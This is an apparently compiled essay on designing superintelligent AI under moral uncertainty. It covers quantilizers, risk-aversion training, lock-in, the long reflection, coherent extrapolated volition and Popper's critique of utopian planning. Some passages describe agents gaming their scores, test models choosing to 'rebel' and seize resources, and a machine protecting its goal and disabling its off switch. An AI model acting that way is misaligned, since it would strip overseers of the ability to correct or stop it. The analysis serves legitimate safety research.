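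*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that researchers should work much more on agents that don't maximize any objective, because the usual approach assumes that some function could adequately make a machine behave morally. One version of this idea would treat overshooting a target as a failure. A machine aiming for an expected value of exactly 10 wouldn't build a maximizer to produce 1,000. But it could still hit its target by choosing at random between a plan worth 5 and a plan worth 1,000, picking the extreme plan about 0.5% of the time. A target for the average therefore isn't enough without limits on the individual plans.

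### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the kind of accident she wanted to avoid, in which an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings causes a crash because its goal doesn't include avoiding one.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, perhaps based on how often careful people would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, counting only part of the last action's probability if needed. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each. A 1% quantilizer takes a random action from the top 1% of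 the base distribution. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions in the base distribution.

Since the quantilizer divides the remaining probabilities by *q*, it chooses any action *a* with probability at most

base probability of *a* / *q*

If people would take some disastrous action one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) takes it at most one time in ten thousand, however high that action scores. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, including harms the designers never thought of, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

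Suppose a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of plans that thoughtful people might make for the universe, and picks at random from the 1% that hedonism ranks highest. If one plan in a million would turn everything into hedonium, a maximizer with access to these plans would choose it if it scored highest. The quantilizer would choose it at most once in ten thousand tries, even if its designers didn't know what was wrong with hedonism.

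Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee by defining a plan's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −*k* in people's own plans, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. For example, if people's plans have an average hidden loss of 0.02 units, a 1% quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) has a hidden loss of at most 2 units on average. No other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions.

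The guarantee disappears if the score can underestimate plans without limit. People's plans might then be good on average only because a few wonderful ones make up for some terrible ones, and the quantilizer could keep only the terrible ones. Moral theories can easily have this fault. For instance, a theory that ignores freedom underrates every plan that protects freedom.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulations. Ordinary learning agents exploited their scores in all three. One that was supposed to drive to a finish line stood on a hill instead, because its score rewarded being far to the right. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.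 The tested quantilizers had only samples of human play and could only approximate an ideal quantilizer's choices, so practical errors can matter more than the guarantee.

The protection also depends on the base distribution. If 1% of its plans lead to hedonium and a hedonist theory ranks those plans highest, a 1% quantilizer will always choose one of them. Plans by committed hedonists would therefore make a poor base, as would any other set of plans in which the worst outcome is common.

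Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and people would take each one independently 1% of the time, so they would take all three one time in a million. A 1% quantilizer that chose the whole plan at once would take all three at most one time in ten thousand. If it chose each step separately, the upper limit on the probability of each would be 0.01/0.01 = 1, so it could take all three with certainty. To keep the original guarantee, a superintelligence would have to quantilize over its entire future as a single choice, and designers would need a base distribution for plans of that length. Even then, a thousand separate machines, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, would have a combined chance of about 10%.

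Competition puts pressure on designers to reduce *q*. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a system that acts like a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If people would find a brilliant solution one time in a billion, a quantilizer can find it half the time only if *q* is at most two in a billion. A *q* that small puts no useful limit on the chance of a disaster whose base probability is one in a million. A company whose rival used a maximizer would have to accept either worse results or less protection.

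Quantilizers have an advantage over satisficers: they are unlikely to build a maximizer if the base distribution reflects what ordinary people do, because ordinary people rarely build one. Arbital considers this the most important idea in the proposal, but notes that a quantilizer may also steer away from good long-run outcomes if those are very improbable as things stand.

### Training caution on small bets

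A reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up Taylor's paper on quantilizers in a discussion of risk-averse AIs. Someone replied that the two ideas are similar in spirit, but that an AI can value each additional unit of resources less and still maximize expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Developers can already train diminishing value into a language model to some extent. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on gambles with astronomically large prizes. Developers can't safely train a system by offering it a real chance to take over the world, so any caution it learns on small bets has to carry over to large ones. In the largest tests, a safe option represented cooperating with humans in return for some resources,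 and a risky one represented rebelling and seizing vastly more. The prompts specified that the sums represented real resources, so that 10^70 dollars would buy 10^60 times as much as $10 billion buys today.

Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The results after training depended on the method:

| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
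| No training | about 2% |
| Training on example answers | 70% |
| A method called tie training | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Models that learned caution on small sums remained partly cautious when the sums were 98 orders of magnitude larger. Zhang and colleagues found similar results with larger and smaller models and with models from two other families. They call the results "encouraging but insufficient", since even their best models chose to rebel about a third of the time. A model that chooses safely 70% of the time would make ten independent safe choices in a row less than 3% of the time. The models were also answering questions about imaginary gambles, and a system with an actual opportunity to seize power might behave differently.

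The caution also partly carried over to other goods, including lives saved. This could be a problem for a machine with a moral goal, because a risk-averse system might save 40 people for sure rather than take an even chance of saving 100, which most people who care only about the number of lives would consider a mistake. Designers would want the system to be cautious about acquiring resources for itself without placing less value on each additional person it could help.

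### If more really is better

On the total view, a machine whose utility has a ceiling could waste almost all the value available to it. Using *x*/(*x* + 1) again, ten galaxies for sure are worth 0.909 and a 90% chance of a hundred billion galaxies is worth just under 0.9, so the machine would take the ten. If value is actually linear in the number of galaxies, it would have given up 90 billion galaxies in expectation to get ten.

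The loss would be smaller if the machine left the other galaxies to people who used them well, but nearly total if it kept them empty as a buffer.

Designers could put the ceiling further away by replacing the 1 in the formula with a larger number. With a trillion, the curve is almost linear up to a hundred billion galaxies, so little of the value would be lost if the total view is right. But over the range of resources it could actually reach, the machine would then behave almost like a total-view maximizer. A ceiling low enough to restrain it would also waste most of the value if value in fact has no ceiling.

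Dividing the machine's credence between the two possibilities doesn't avoid this choice. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value, any credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that value follows *x*/(*x* + 1) and gives 1% credence to a linear theory on which each galaxy is worth 1. Ten galaxies for sure have an expected value of 0.99 × 0.909 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.0. A one in a million chance of a hundred billion galaxies has an expected value of about 1,000, nearly all of it from the linear theory. The machine would take the gamble and almost certainly end up with nothing, even though it was 99% sure that the gamble was a terrible choice. Bargaining between the theories could prevent this, but the machine would then no longer be maximizing expected value across them.

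A quantilizer can lose just as much. If the best possible plan is worth more than all the others combined, and people would think of it one time in a billion, a 1% quantilizer will choose it at most one time in ten million. Someone certain of the total view therefore has a reason to build a maximizer, but designers who seriously doubt that view have a reason to accept the loss, because the same limit applies to any equally rare plan that their theory ranks first by mistake.

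## Committing to a theory now or keeping the question open

Designers who doubt their theory could also postpone the choice. This would preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Lock-in destroys option value because it is a state in which nobody can in practice still change values or institutions.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a superintelligence must follow one of two moral theories, and its designers give 60% credence to the first and 40% to the second. Following the right theory is worth 100 and following the wrong one is worth nothing. Committing to the first theory now has an expected value of 60. If the designers wait until someone can identify the right theory with 90% accuracy, the expected value is 90, minus whatever is lost by delaying. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 30.

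Someone might also capture the process in the meantime. A government could seize the machine, for instance, and give it a goal of its own. If *d* is the share of value lost to delay, *q* is the chance of capture, and a captured future is worthless, then waiting is worth

90 × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *q*)

This is more than 60 when (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) is more than two-thirds. If delay doesn't reduce the value, the designers should accept up to a one in three chance of capture. If delay reduces the value by 10%, the limit falls to about 26%, and if by 20%, to about 17%.

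The limit also depends on what the captors would do. If they had a 40% chance of following the right theory, and delay did no harm, waiting would be better than committing now up to a 60% chance of capture. If they would create a world as bad as the best world is good, the limit would be about 16%.

People who are nearly certain of a theory have little reason to wait. If acting on the right theory is worth 100 points, someone who is 99% sure of hedonism can expect to gain at most one point from further thought, so she should refuse any delay that loses more than that. A machine with hedonism as its final goal has even less reason to wait, because it evaluates every delay by the pleasure lost.

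### How a machine could close the question

A superintelligence could commit too early to a moral theory, even a wrong one, in three steps. First, it settles on a theory, either because its designers chose one or because its own confidence in one rose until more inquiry no longer seemed worth the delay. It then protects that goal from change, which Bostrom argued agents normally have reason to do. Finally, it removes the means of correction, such as its off switch, rival AIs and people who could build a replacement.

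Even a machine that was still unsure which moral theory is right might take control of the world so that it could think undisturbed. Only the machine would then be able to decide the question.

Human rulers have rarely managed to fix values for long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists some of the reasons. Other countries invade, as they did when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Leaders die, new technologies change what people value, and soldiers join rebellions. AI that could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person might remove all of these obstacles. An institution could store its values in digital minds, keep copies in many places, and correct copying errors almost perfectly. When it faced a new kind of problem, it could start a fresh copy of an original mind and ask for its judgement. If it had no military or economic rivals,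 it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent new rivals from emerging.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they don't estimate how likely this is. They are less sure that its AI systems could keep learning without their values drifting. A very cautious institution could prevent drift by forbidding any reasoning that might cause it, which at the extreme would mean "halting progress in philosophy".

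Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that the argument assumes a single institution with uncontested power, which no institution in history has had. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one from emerging. This is a good reason to think lock-in is less likely than its feasibility suggests. But a superintelligence that could impose one moral theory on everyone would already be such an institution, so these safeguards would have to work before it existed.

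People might also fail to notice lock-in while it is happening, because there may be no single moment when the choice becomes final. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant power could first secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and grow more confident in its values along the way.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity should settle its values before acting on them in irreversible ways. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend a long time working out what it wants, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. People wouldn't have to answer every question in ethics, but they would need to be confident about the broad shape of their aim before each bold step, such as redesigning human biology.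 Ord suggests the reflection could take centuries or more, and William MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

Under the proposal, someone has to decide at the start which actions are irreversible, who may take part in the discussion, how much agreement is enough to end it, and who stops people from acting early. Ord would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could prevent one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warns that a world run from a single point of control might itself lock in bad values.

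The economist Robin Hanson argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a few rules would not be enough to prevent irreversible change. He considers such change ordinary, because many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

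Hanson adds that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. He also quotes the writer Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. In the model, a reflection that never ends is as bad as capture if the permanent waiting period is worth little.

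Goldstein and Salib also argue that a 200-year reflection meant to precede radical social change would have to block even modest economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale changes society radically. If the reflection is instead what free societies have been doing for centuries, Goldstein and Salib ask what new process its supporters are proposing.

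These objections are convincing against a pause on all irreversible change, but weaker against a pause only on giving a superintelligence a permanent goal and claiming distant galaxies. Under the narrower pause, people could go on getting richer, curing diseases and changing their minds. Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. Even so, someone would need to enforce the pause against anyone with enough computers or spacecraft, and the enforcer would be an obvious target for capture.

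### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI could do the reflecting for people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

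Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. Muehlhauser and Helm saw promise in this kind of proposal.

Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction of people's later wishes can be poor. Spread is how unpredictable those wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person now. Where the spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks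 this may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Later in the essay he becomes less sure about building in such rules, because a requirement for broad agreement could make the programmers' early mistakes hard to undo.

Yudkowsky intends the procedure only as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. For the same reason, he would start with one AI for everybody rather than a separate one for each person. A collective system could later give everyone an AI of their own, but separate AIs could never rewrite the rules between them.

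The programmers would still have to choose whose minds to extrapolate, and how. Yudkowsky acknowledges that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that different starting procedures might lead to different stable outcomes. He would include every living human and let the result of the extrapolation settle the status of chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also accepts that coherent extrapolated volition could have a terrible result. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them. A bill of rights in the original program could forbid this, but he refuses to write one because he thinks the programmers would then be taking over the world. He considers a weaker safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

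A judge could easily reject a good future. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of changes we regard as progress. A judge who saw a galaxy of hedonium would probably say no whether or not hedonism was true. But erring towards no preserves option value, because people can try again after a mistaken no, while a mistaken yes may be final.

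The main advantage of this approach over a long reflection by humans is speed. It would remove nearly all the delay in finding an answer, but not the delay in getting people to accept it. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions very different from what people believe. Society could force everyone to obey those conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, in which case it might persuade few people.

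### The price of delay

On the total view, waiting looks like an enormous loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that our supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human mind needs 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay in colonizing it would then prevent about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even if it could support only biological humans, ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

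Bostrom concludes from these figures that standard utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, although the figures seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas a catastrophe can lose everything. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

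His definition of these catastrophes includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. Permanently giving a superintelligence the wrong moral theory would qualify, so his argument also supports waiting to find the right one. If the future will last a billion years, waiting a thousand years loses about a millionth of its value. In the model, *d* is then almost zero, and the decision depends on the chance of capture and on how much people would learn.

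The calculation changes for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom writes that such a person has to balance the risk that those people die of old age during the wait against the risk that a catastrophe kills them. He returns to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

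Olle Häggström, who also criticised Bostrom's Milky Way preserve, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion is narrower than it may sound. In an introductory note, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal point of view but left that out because of length, and that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

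The interests of living people are a reason to develop medicine quickly, but they don't require anyone to settle what happens to distant galaxies. If a superintelligence could help cure ageing without having a permanent moral goal, people could have the cure and keep the larger question open. One reader of Hanson's post suggested extending lives to 10,000 years first and using that time to decide whether to live for the next million.

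### Whether later people would find the answer and act on it

The model's 90% figure depends on the assumption that people who wait will find the right theory and then follow it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people with power are unlikely to converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and also be motivated to pursue it. They would have to be motivated to pursue whatever turns out to be best. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best lacks this motivation if she would carry on after learning that something else was better.

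Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, and each person could have billions of simulations of her own reflection. But politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook, and people might do the same with AI. They might also ignore the results of their simulated reflection. If you suspected that, after countless years of thought, you would no longer give your partner's interests any special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. The arguments that would eventually change your mind might also be too hard to follow now, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to follow the case for online privacy.

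Greater wealth may not lead people to spend much more on doing good, even once their own wants are satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Past moral progress is also limited evidence of future progress, because much of it came from oppressed groups that organised and protested. Chickens, people who don't exist yet, and digital minds whose makers designed them never to complain can't do this.

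Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, is one of two views about the nature of ethics that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider in their main argument. They think realism makes agreement more likely, but that the truth would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and do nothing about it, like some people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

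Under anti-realism, there are no objective moral truths. On the simplest version, a better outcome is just one that you prefer, and people clearly prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, it is one that you would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. But then each person has to choose that process, including how much to trust her first intuitions and how far she is willing to move from them. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect people with different starting points to answer all these questions the same way.

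Goldstein and Salib reply to the claim that people would avoid moral truth. A person can retreat to the desert to protect her beliefs, but she may die there, and anyone who wants to spread their views has to talk to people who might change those views. If open exchange tends towards truth and not just towards catchy ideas, avoidance should lose in the long run. That is a big assumption, and the argument also requires competition to continue, since a group whose superintelligence supplied everything it needed could stay isolated without harm.

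These doubts make waiting less attractive. Suppose people have a 90% chance of finding the right theory but only a 60% chance of acting on it if they find it, and otherwise produce nothing of value. Waiting is then worth 54 even without delay or capture, while committing now would be worth 60. Designers who already want to do what is right might therefore worry that their successors won't.

But the same argument lowers the value of committing now. If a hedonist's maximizer must have exactly the right account of pleasure, its designers' chance of success is lower than their 60% credence in hedonism. If they had a one in 20 chance of choosing the right account, committing now would be worth 3. Even with a one in three chance of capture, later people would need just over a 4.5% chance, rather than 90%, of finding the right account and following it to do better.

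In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of the best possible, leaving aside the risk of astronomical suffering. He thinks the most likely way to get close to the best is moral trade between groups that still disagree. On that view, waiting is valuable partly because it keeps several groups in a position to bargain, and a machine that had already adopted one theory would end the bargaining.

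### How long to wait

People probably learn most in the early years of an inquiry, while the danger of capture continues for as long as the question stays open. Suppose accuracy starts at 60% and closes half of the remaining gap to 90% every ten years. Suppose also that people act on what they learn, that delay has no other cost, and that capture makes the future worthless:

| Years of waiting | Accuracy | Value if capture risk is 1% a year | Value if capture risk is 0.1% a year |
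|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 75% | 68 | 74 |
| 20 | 82.5% | 67 | 81 |
| 50 | 89% | 54 | 85 |
| 100 | 90% | 33 | 81 |
| 400 | 90% | 2 | 60 |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises accuracy by a larger percentage than the yearly chance of capture. The best time to stop is after about 14 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and after about 45 years if it is 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, waiting 400 years is barely better than not waiting at all. A million-year reflection would be better than not waiting only if the risk were below about one in 2.5 million a year.

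Cutting the yearly risk of capture from 1% to 0.1% raises the best achievable value from about 68 to about 85. If the risk stays at 1% but the inquiry approaches 100% accuracy instead of 90%, with the gap still halving every ten years, the best achievable value rises only to about 74. With these numbers, the designers would gain more by protecting the inquiry from capture than by perfecting its accuracy.

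## The case against designing a whole society, applied to AI

Designers who wait still expect to choose one theory for everybody eventually. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that nobody should make such a choice. He called it utopian social engineering, which means remaking a whole society to fit a fixed ideal. Some of his objections are about how little planners know, and these might not apply to a superintelligence. He also objected to what planners do to people who disagree, a problem that more intelligence doesn't obviously solve.

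### Blueprints and repairs

Popper's 1947 address *Utopia and Violence* traces utopianism to reasoning that sounds like common sense. On this reasoning, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so political action is rational only if people first settle what kind of society they ultimately want. Giving a superintelligence a theory of value to maximize also fixes the end before any action is chosen. The designers don't have to describe the ideal society themselves, because the machine can work out which reachable world ranks highest and use that as its blueprint.

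Popper's alternative, piecemeal social engineering, is to remove the most urgent evils by direct means, such as a minimum income for everybody or new hospitals. Reformers change one institution at a time, watch the results and adjust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Popper thought people could agree about evils more easily than about ideals, since they encounter poverty and disease every day but can only imagine an ideal society.

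This is too hopeful, because people disagree bitterly about whether abortion or meat farming is an evil at all. Popper's advice is also safe only when combined with his cautious method. He held that politics should reduce misery and leave happiness to private effort, a view close to negative utilitarianism. In 1958 R. N. Smart replied that a ruler who followed such a principle should painlessly kill everyone. A maximizer might reach that conclusion, though a government that builds hospitals one at a time is unlikely to.

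### What a planner would have to know

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wrote that the knowledge needed for large-scale social engineering "is simply non-existent". In *We can work it out* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander points out an ambiguity in Popper's argument. Popper says we cannot have this knowledge, but his only reason is that nobody has enough experience of such planning, and more experience might provide it. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union in effect tested this, and that its failure suggests Popper was right.

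He gives two examples. Soviet planners based coffin quotas on forecasts of deaths, so if the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the workshops still had to make all 1,000. Sofas and chandeliers kept getting heavier because planners judged factories by how much raw material they used.

A superintelligence could count deaths as they happened and stop making unneeded coffins the same day. Faster information wouldn't have fixed the heavy chandeliers, though, unless somebody also changed the planners' measure, because the factories were doing well by weight. A machine with a mistaken moral theory as its final goal would have the same problem as the planners, and it would be far more skilled at maximizing the wrong thing.

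The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners lack much useful knowledge about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. This knowledge is scattered among countless people and soon goes out of date. Prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and its users economize or find substitutes without needing to know why. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might reach the same result, but he called this "just conceptually possible".

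Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could make it practical. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. If a manager's knowledge of local tastes can't leave her head, it is more efficient for her to own the café as well, because her effort to learn those tastes then pays off even if negotiations with headquarters fail. Once AI can record and transfer what she knows, this advantage disappears, and the need for coordination can decide who should own what. In their basic model of coordination, central ownership is certain to produce more if

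λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other term, α, is the share of that output she could produce alone with the same effort. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6. If she can produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough to make central ownership better. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's sales data can now give the executive the advantage. They also discuss conditions that still favour local control, and warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

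In a Khaleej Times column, the economist Daron Acemoglu draws the opposite implication from Hayek's work, that if local knowledge by its nature can't enter into statistics, even an all-powerful language model couldn't use it. That may be true of some skills, but sales records already capture a good deal of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. Hayek's argument is also weaker against partial centralization. A reader of another Cosmos Institute essay accepted that AI won't produce a completely planned economy, but pointed out that society could still become far more centralized than it is today.

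Hayek's problem might return if the society contained billions of digital minds as complex as the planner, since being smarter than humans wouldn't make the planner smarter than all those minds together. But a maximizer could avoid this problem by making simpler minds. Hayek was discussing how to serve ends whose importance only the individuals know. A hedonist machine that replaced those individuals with copies of one blissful mind would need little local knowledge, because what it learned about one copy would be true of the rest.

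In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described human planners who simplified what they governed. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of trees of one species and one age, often Norway spruce. These uniform stands were easier to count, manage and sell. The first generation grew well. Later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

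A superintelligence would have understood the soil and avoided the foresters' mistake in Scott's example. But villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' figures. A perfectly informed forester who was maximizing timber would have taken those away too.

### Plans too large to test

Popper also objected that nobody can test a plan for a whole society part by part. If reformers change ten institutions at once and things get worse, they can't easily tell which change caused it. They end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

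Reforming one thing at a time can miss improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose a society's present state is worth 50, either of two reforms alone would lower this to 45, and both together would raise it to 70. A reformer who tries each separately will reject both, leaving the society at 50. Alexander uses cases like this to argue that Popper offers a false choice between single repairs and total reconstruction. He recommends working on a connected set of problems together, as Franklin Roosevelt did with the New Deal and Clement Attlee's government did in Britain after the Second World War. People may have to accept that things will get worse for a while first.

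This is a good criticism of Popper, and it favours a planner that can examine more combinations than people can. A superintelligence might test millions of them in simulations. But the example assumes everyone agrees that 70 is better than 50. If a simulation predicts that a redesigned society will have twice as much pleasure and no friendship, running it again won't settle whether that is an improvement. If the simulated people are detailed enough to be conscious, every failed test also harms them.

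### Changing minds and settling disputes

Big projects take so long that people may stop wanting them before they are finished. Alexander's example is London's Elizabeth line, a single railway that grew out of ideas from 1919 and opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations. Popper argued that planners who revise their ideal whenever opinions change may go in circles, while those who refuse to revise it have to stop opinions from changing, through propaganda, censorship and the destruction of all opposition. They must then "mould" people to fit the new society, despite having promised one fit for people to live in.

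A superintelligence could build a new society much faster than any government, and its final goal needn't change along the way, but people's goals still would. It could follow those changes, as coherent extrapolated volition is meant to do, but then it wouldn't be carrying out a fixed theory. If it kept to a fixed theory, it would have to ignore people or change them. Greater ability makes this danger worse, because an extremely persuasive machine might change people without anyone noticing. Popper counted propaganda as a form of violence, so the use of persuasion instead of force wouldn't have reassured him.

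Popper's last objection is that no science can decide between ultimate ends, so rival utopians are like followers of rival religions, and each must convert the others or crush them. If a superintelligence could discover moral truths, Popper may have been wrong about the limits of reason. But some people would reject the discovery, and somebody would still have to decide whether to force it on them.

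Even if the machine convinced everyone honestly, it would not be reasonable in Popper's sense, which requires each side to be ready to learn from the other. A machine with a permanent moral goal can admit mistakes about physics or about what people feel, but no argument about ethics will change its goal. Popper also thought the basic political question was how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. A superintelligence that had disabled its off switch would fail that test even if its moral theory were true.

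The objections about consent and about how people form their values can still hold however much the planner knows. But they won't persuade a convinced hedonist, who thinks consent matters only through its effects on pleasure and suffering. A machine that reliably produced the best balance of the two would give her everything she wants from a government.

### The charge of utopianism

The Cosmos Institute drew on this tradition in its 2026 criticism of the Saturation View, MacAskill's proposal that near-copies of existing experiences should count for less and less. Its essay follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that nobody could know in advance which way of life would suit a person, and that societies find out by permitting "experiments in living". On this view, people need variety to discover what is valuable, and even to create it, so a theorist who decides beforehand which experiences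 are worthwhile has skipped the process that would justify the decision. The essay adds that an answer about what is valuable gains its standing by surviving other people's objections.

The essay also accuses MacAskill of historicism, Popper's term for the belief that laws of history determine where society is going. This charge is wrong because MacAskill ranks possible futures without predicting which one will happen. The essay grants that some futures are much better than others, so it already accepts part of a ranking.

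The argument from Mill is better, and superhuman knowledge may not overcome it. A machine might try to learn the results of Mill's experiments by simulating them. If people form their values by living, the simulated people would also have to live, argue and change their minds, so the machine would need to let a simulated free society run before it knew what to design.

Critics have made similar charges against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities. Émile Torres and others call it utopian, and fear that people who imagine trillions of blissful lives will excuse terrible acts to bring them about. Popper insisted that no number of happy later generations justifies sacrificing the present one. On the total view this is false, and even people who reject that view may think Popper goes too far, because they think the present generation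 should accept some losses to limit climate change.

Some critics go further and compare effective altruism to a paperclip maximizer. They argue that the movement does good because it is weak, and that with enough power it would create a world that looked dystopian to anyone with even a slightly different idea of the good. They would prefer a coalition of groups with different aims, each too weak to take control. "Even slightly" is an exaggeration, since a theory with the right structure and slightly wrong weights loses very little value. The case for dividing power among several groups doesn't depend on that claim.

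The usual reply is that longtermists have no blueprint. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, "I have no clue what that good society looks like" when asked about a society that humans would share with trillions of AIs. He also rejects utopianism in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), because past utopias look dystopian to us and ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. This is a fair defence of MacAskill, but it would not excuse a designer who gave a superintelligence the total view as its goal, because the superintelligence would then draw up the blueprint that the designer claimed not to have.

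MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform is also flawed, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and a reformer who looks only for the most urgent one can't decide whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom. Small steps can also end in lock-in. Suppose a government gives AI systems control of tax collection, then policing, then the drafting of laws, and each step works better than what came before. Popper's method requires that people can reverse a change that goes wrong, and at some point they may lose that ability. A piecemeal reformer could refuse any step that can't be undone, but she would have to look well beyond the next problem to recognize one.

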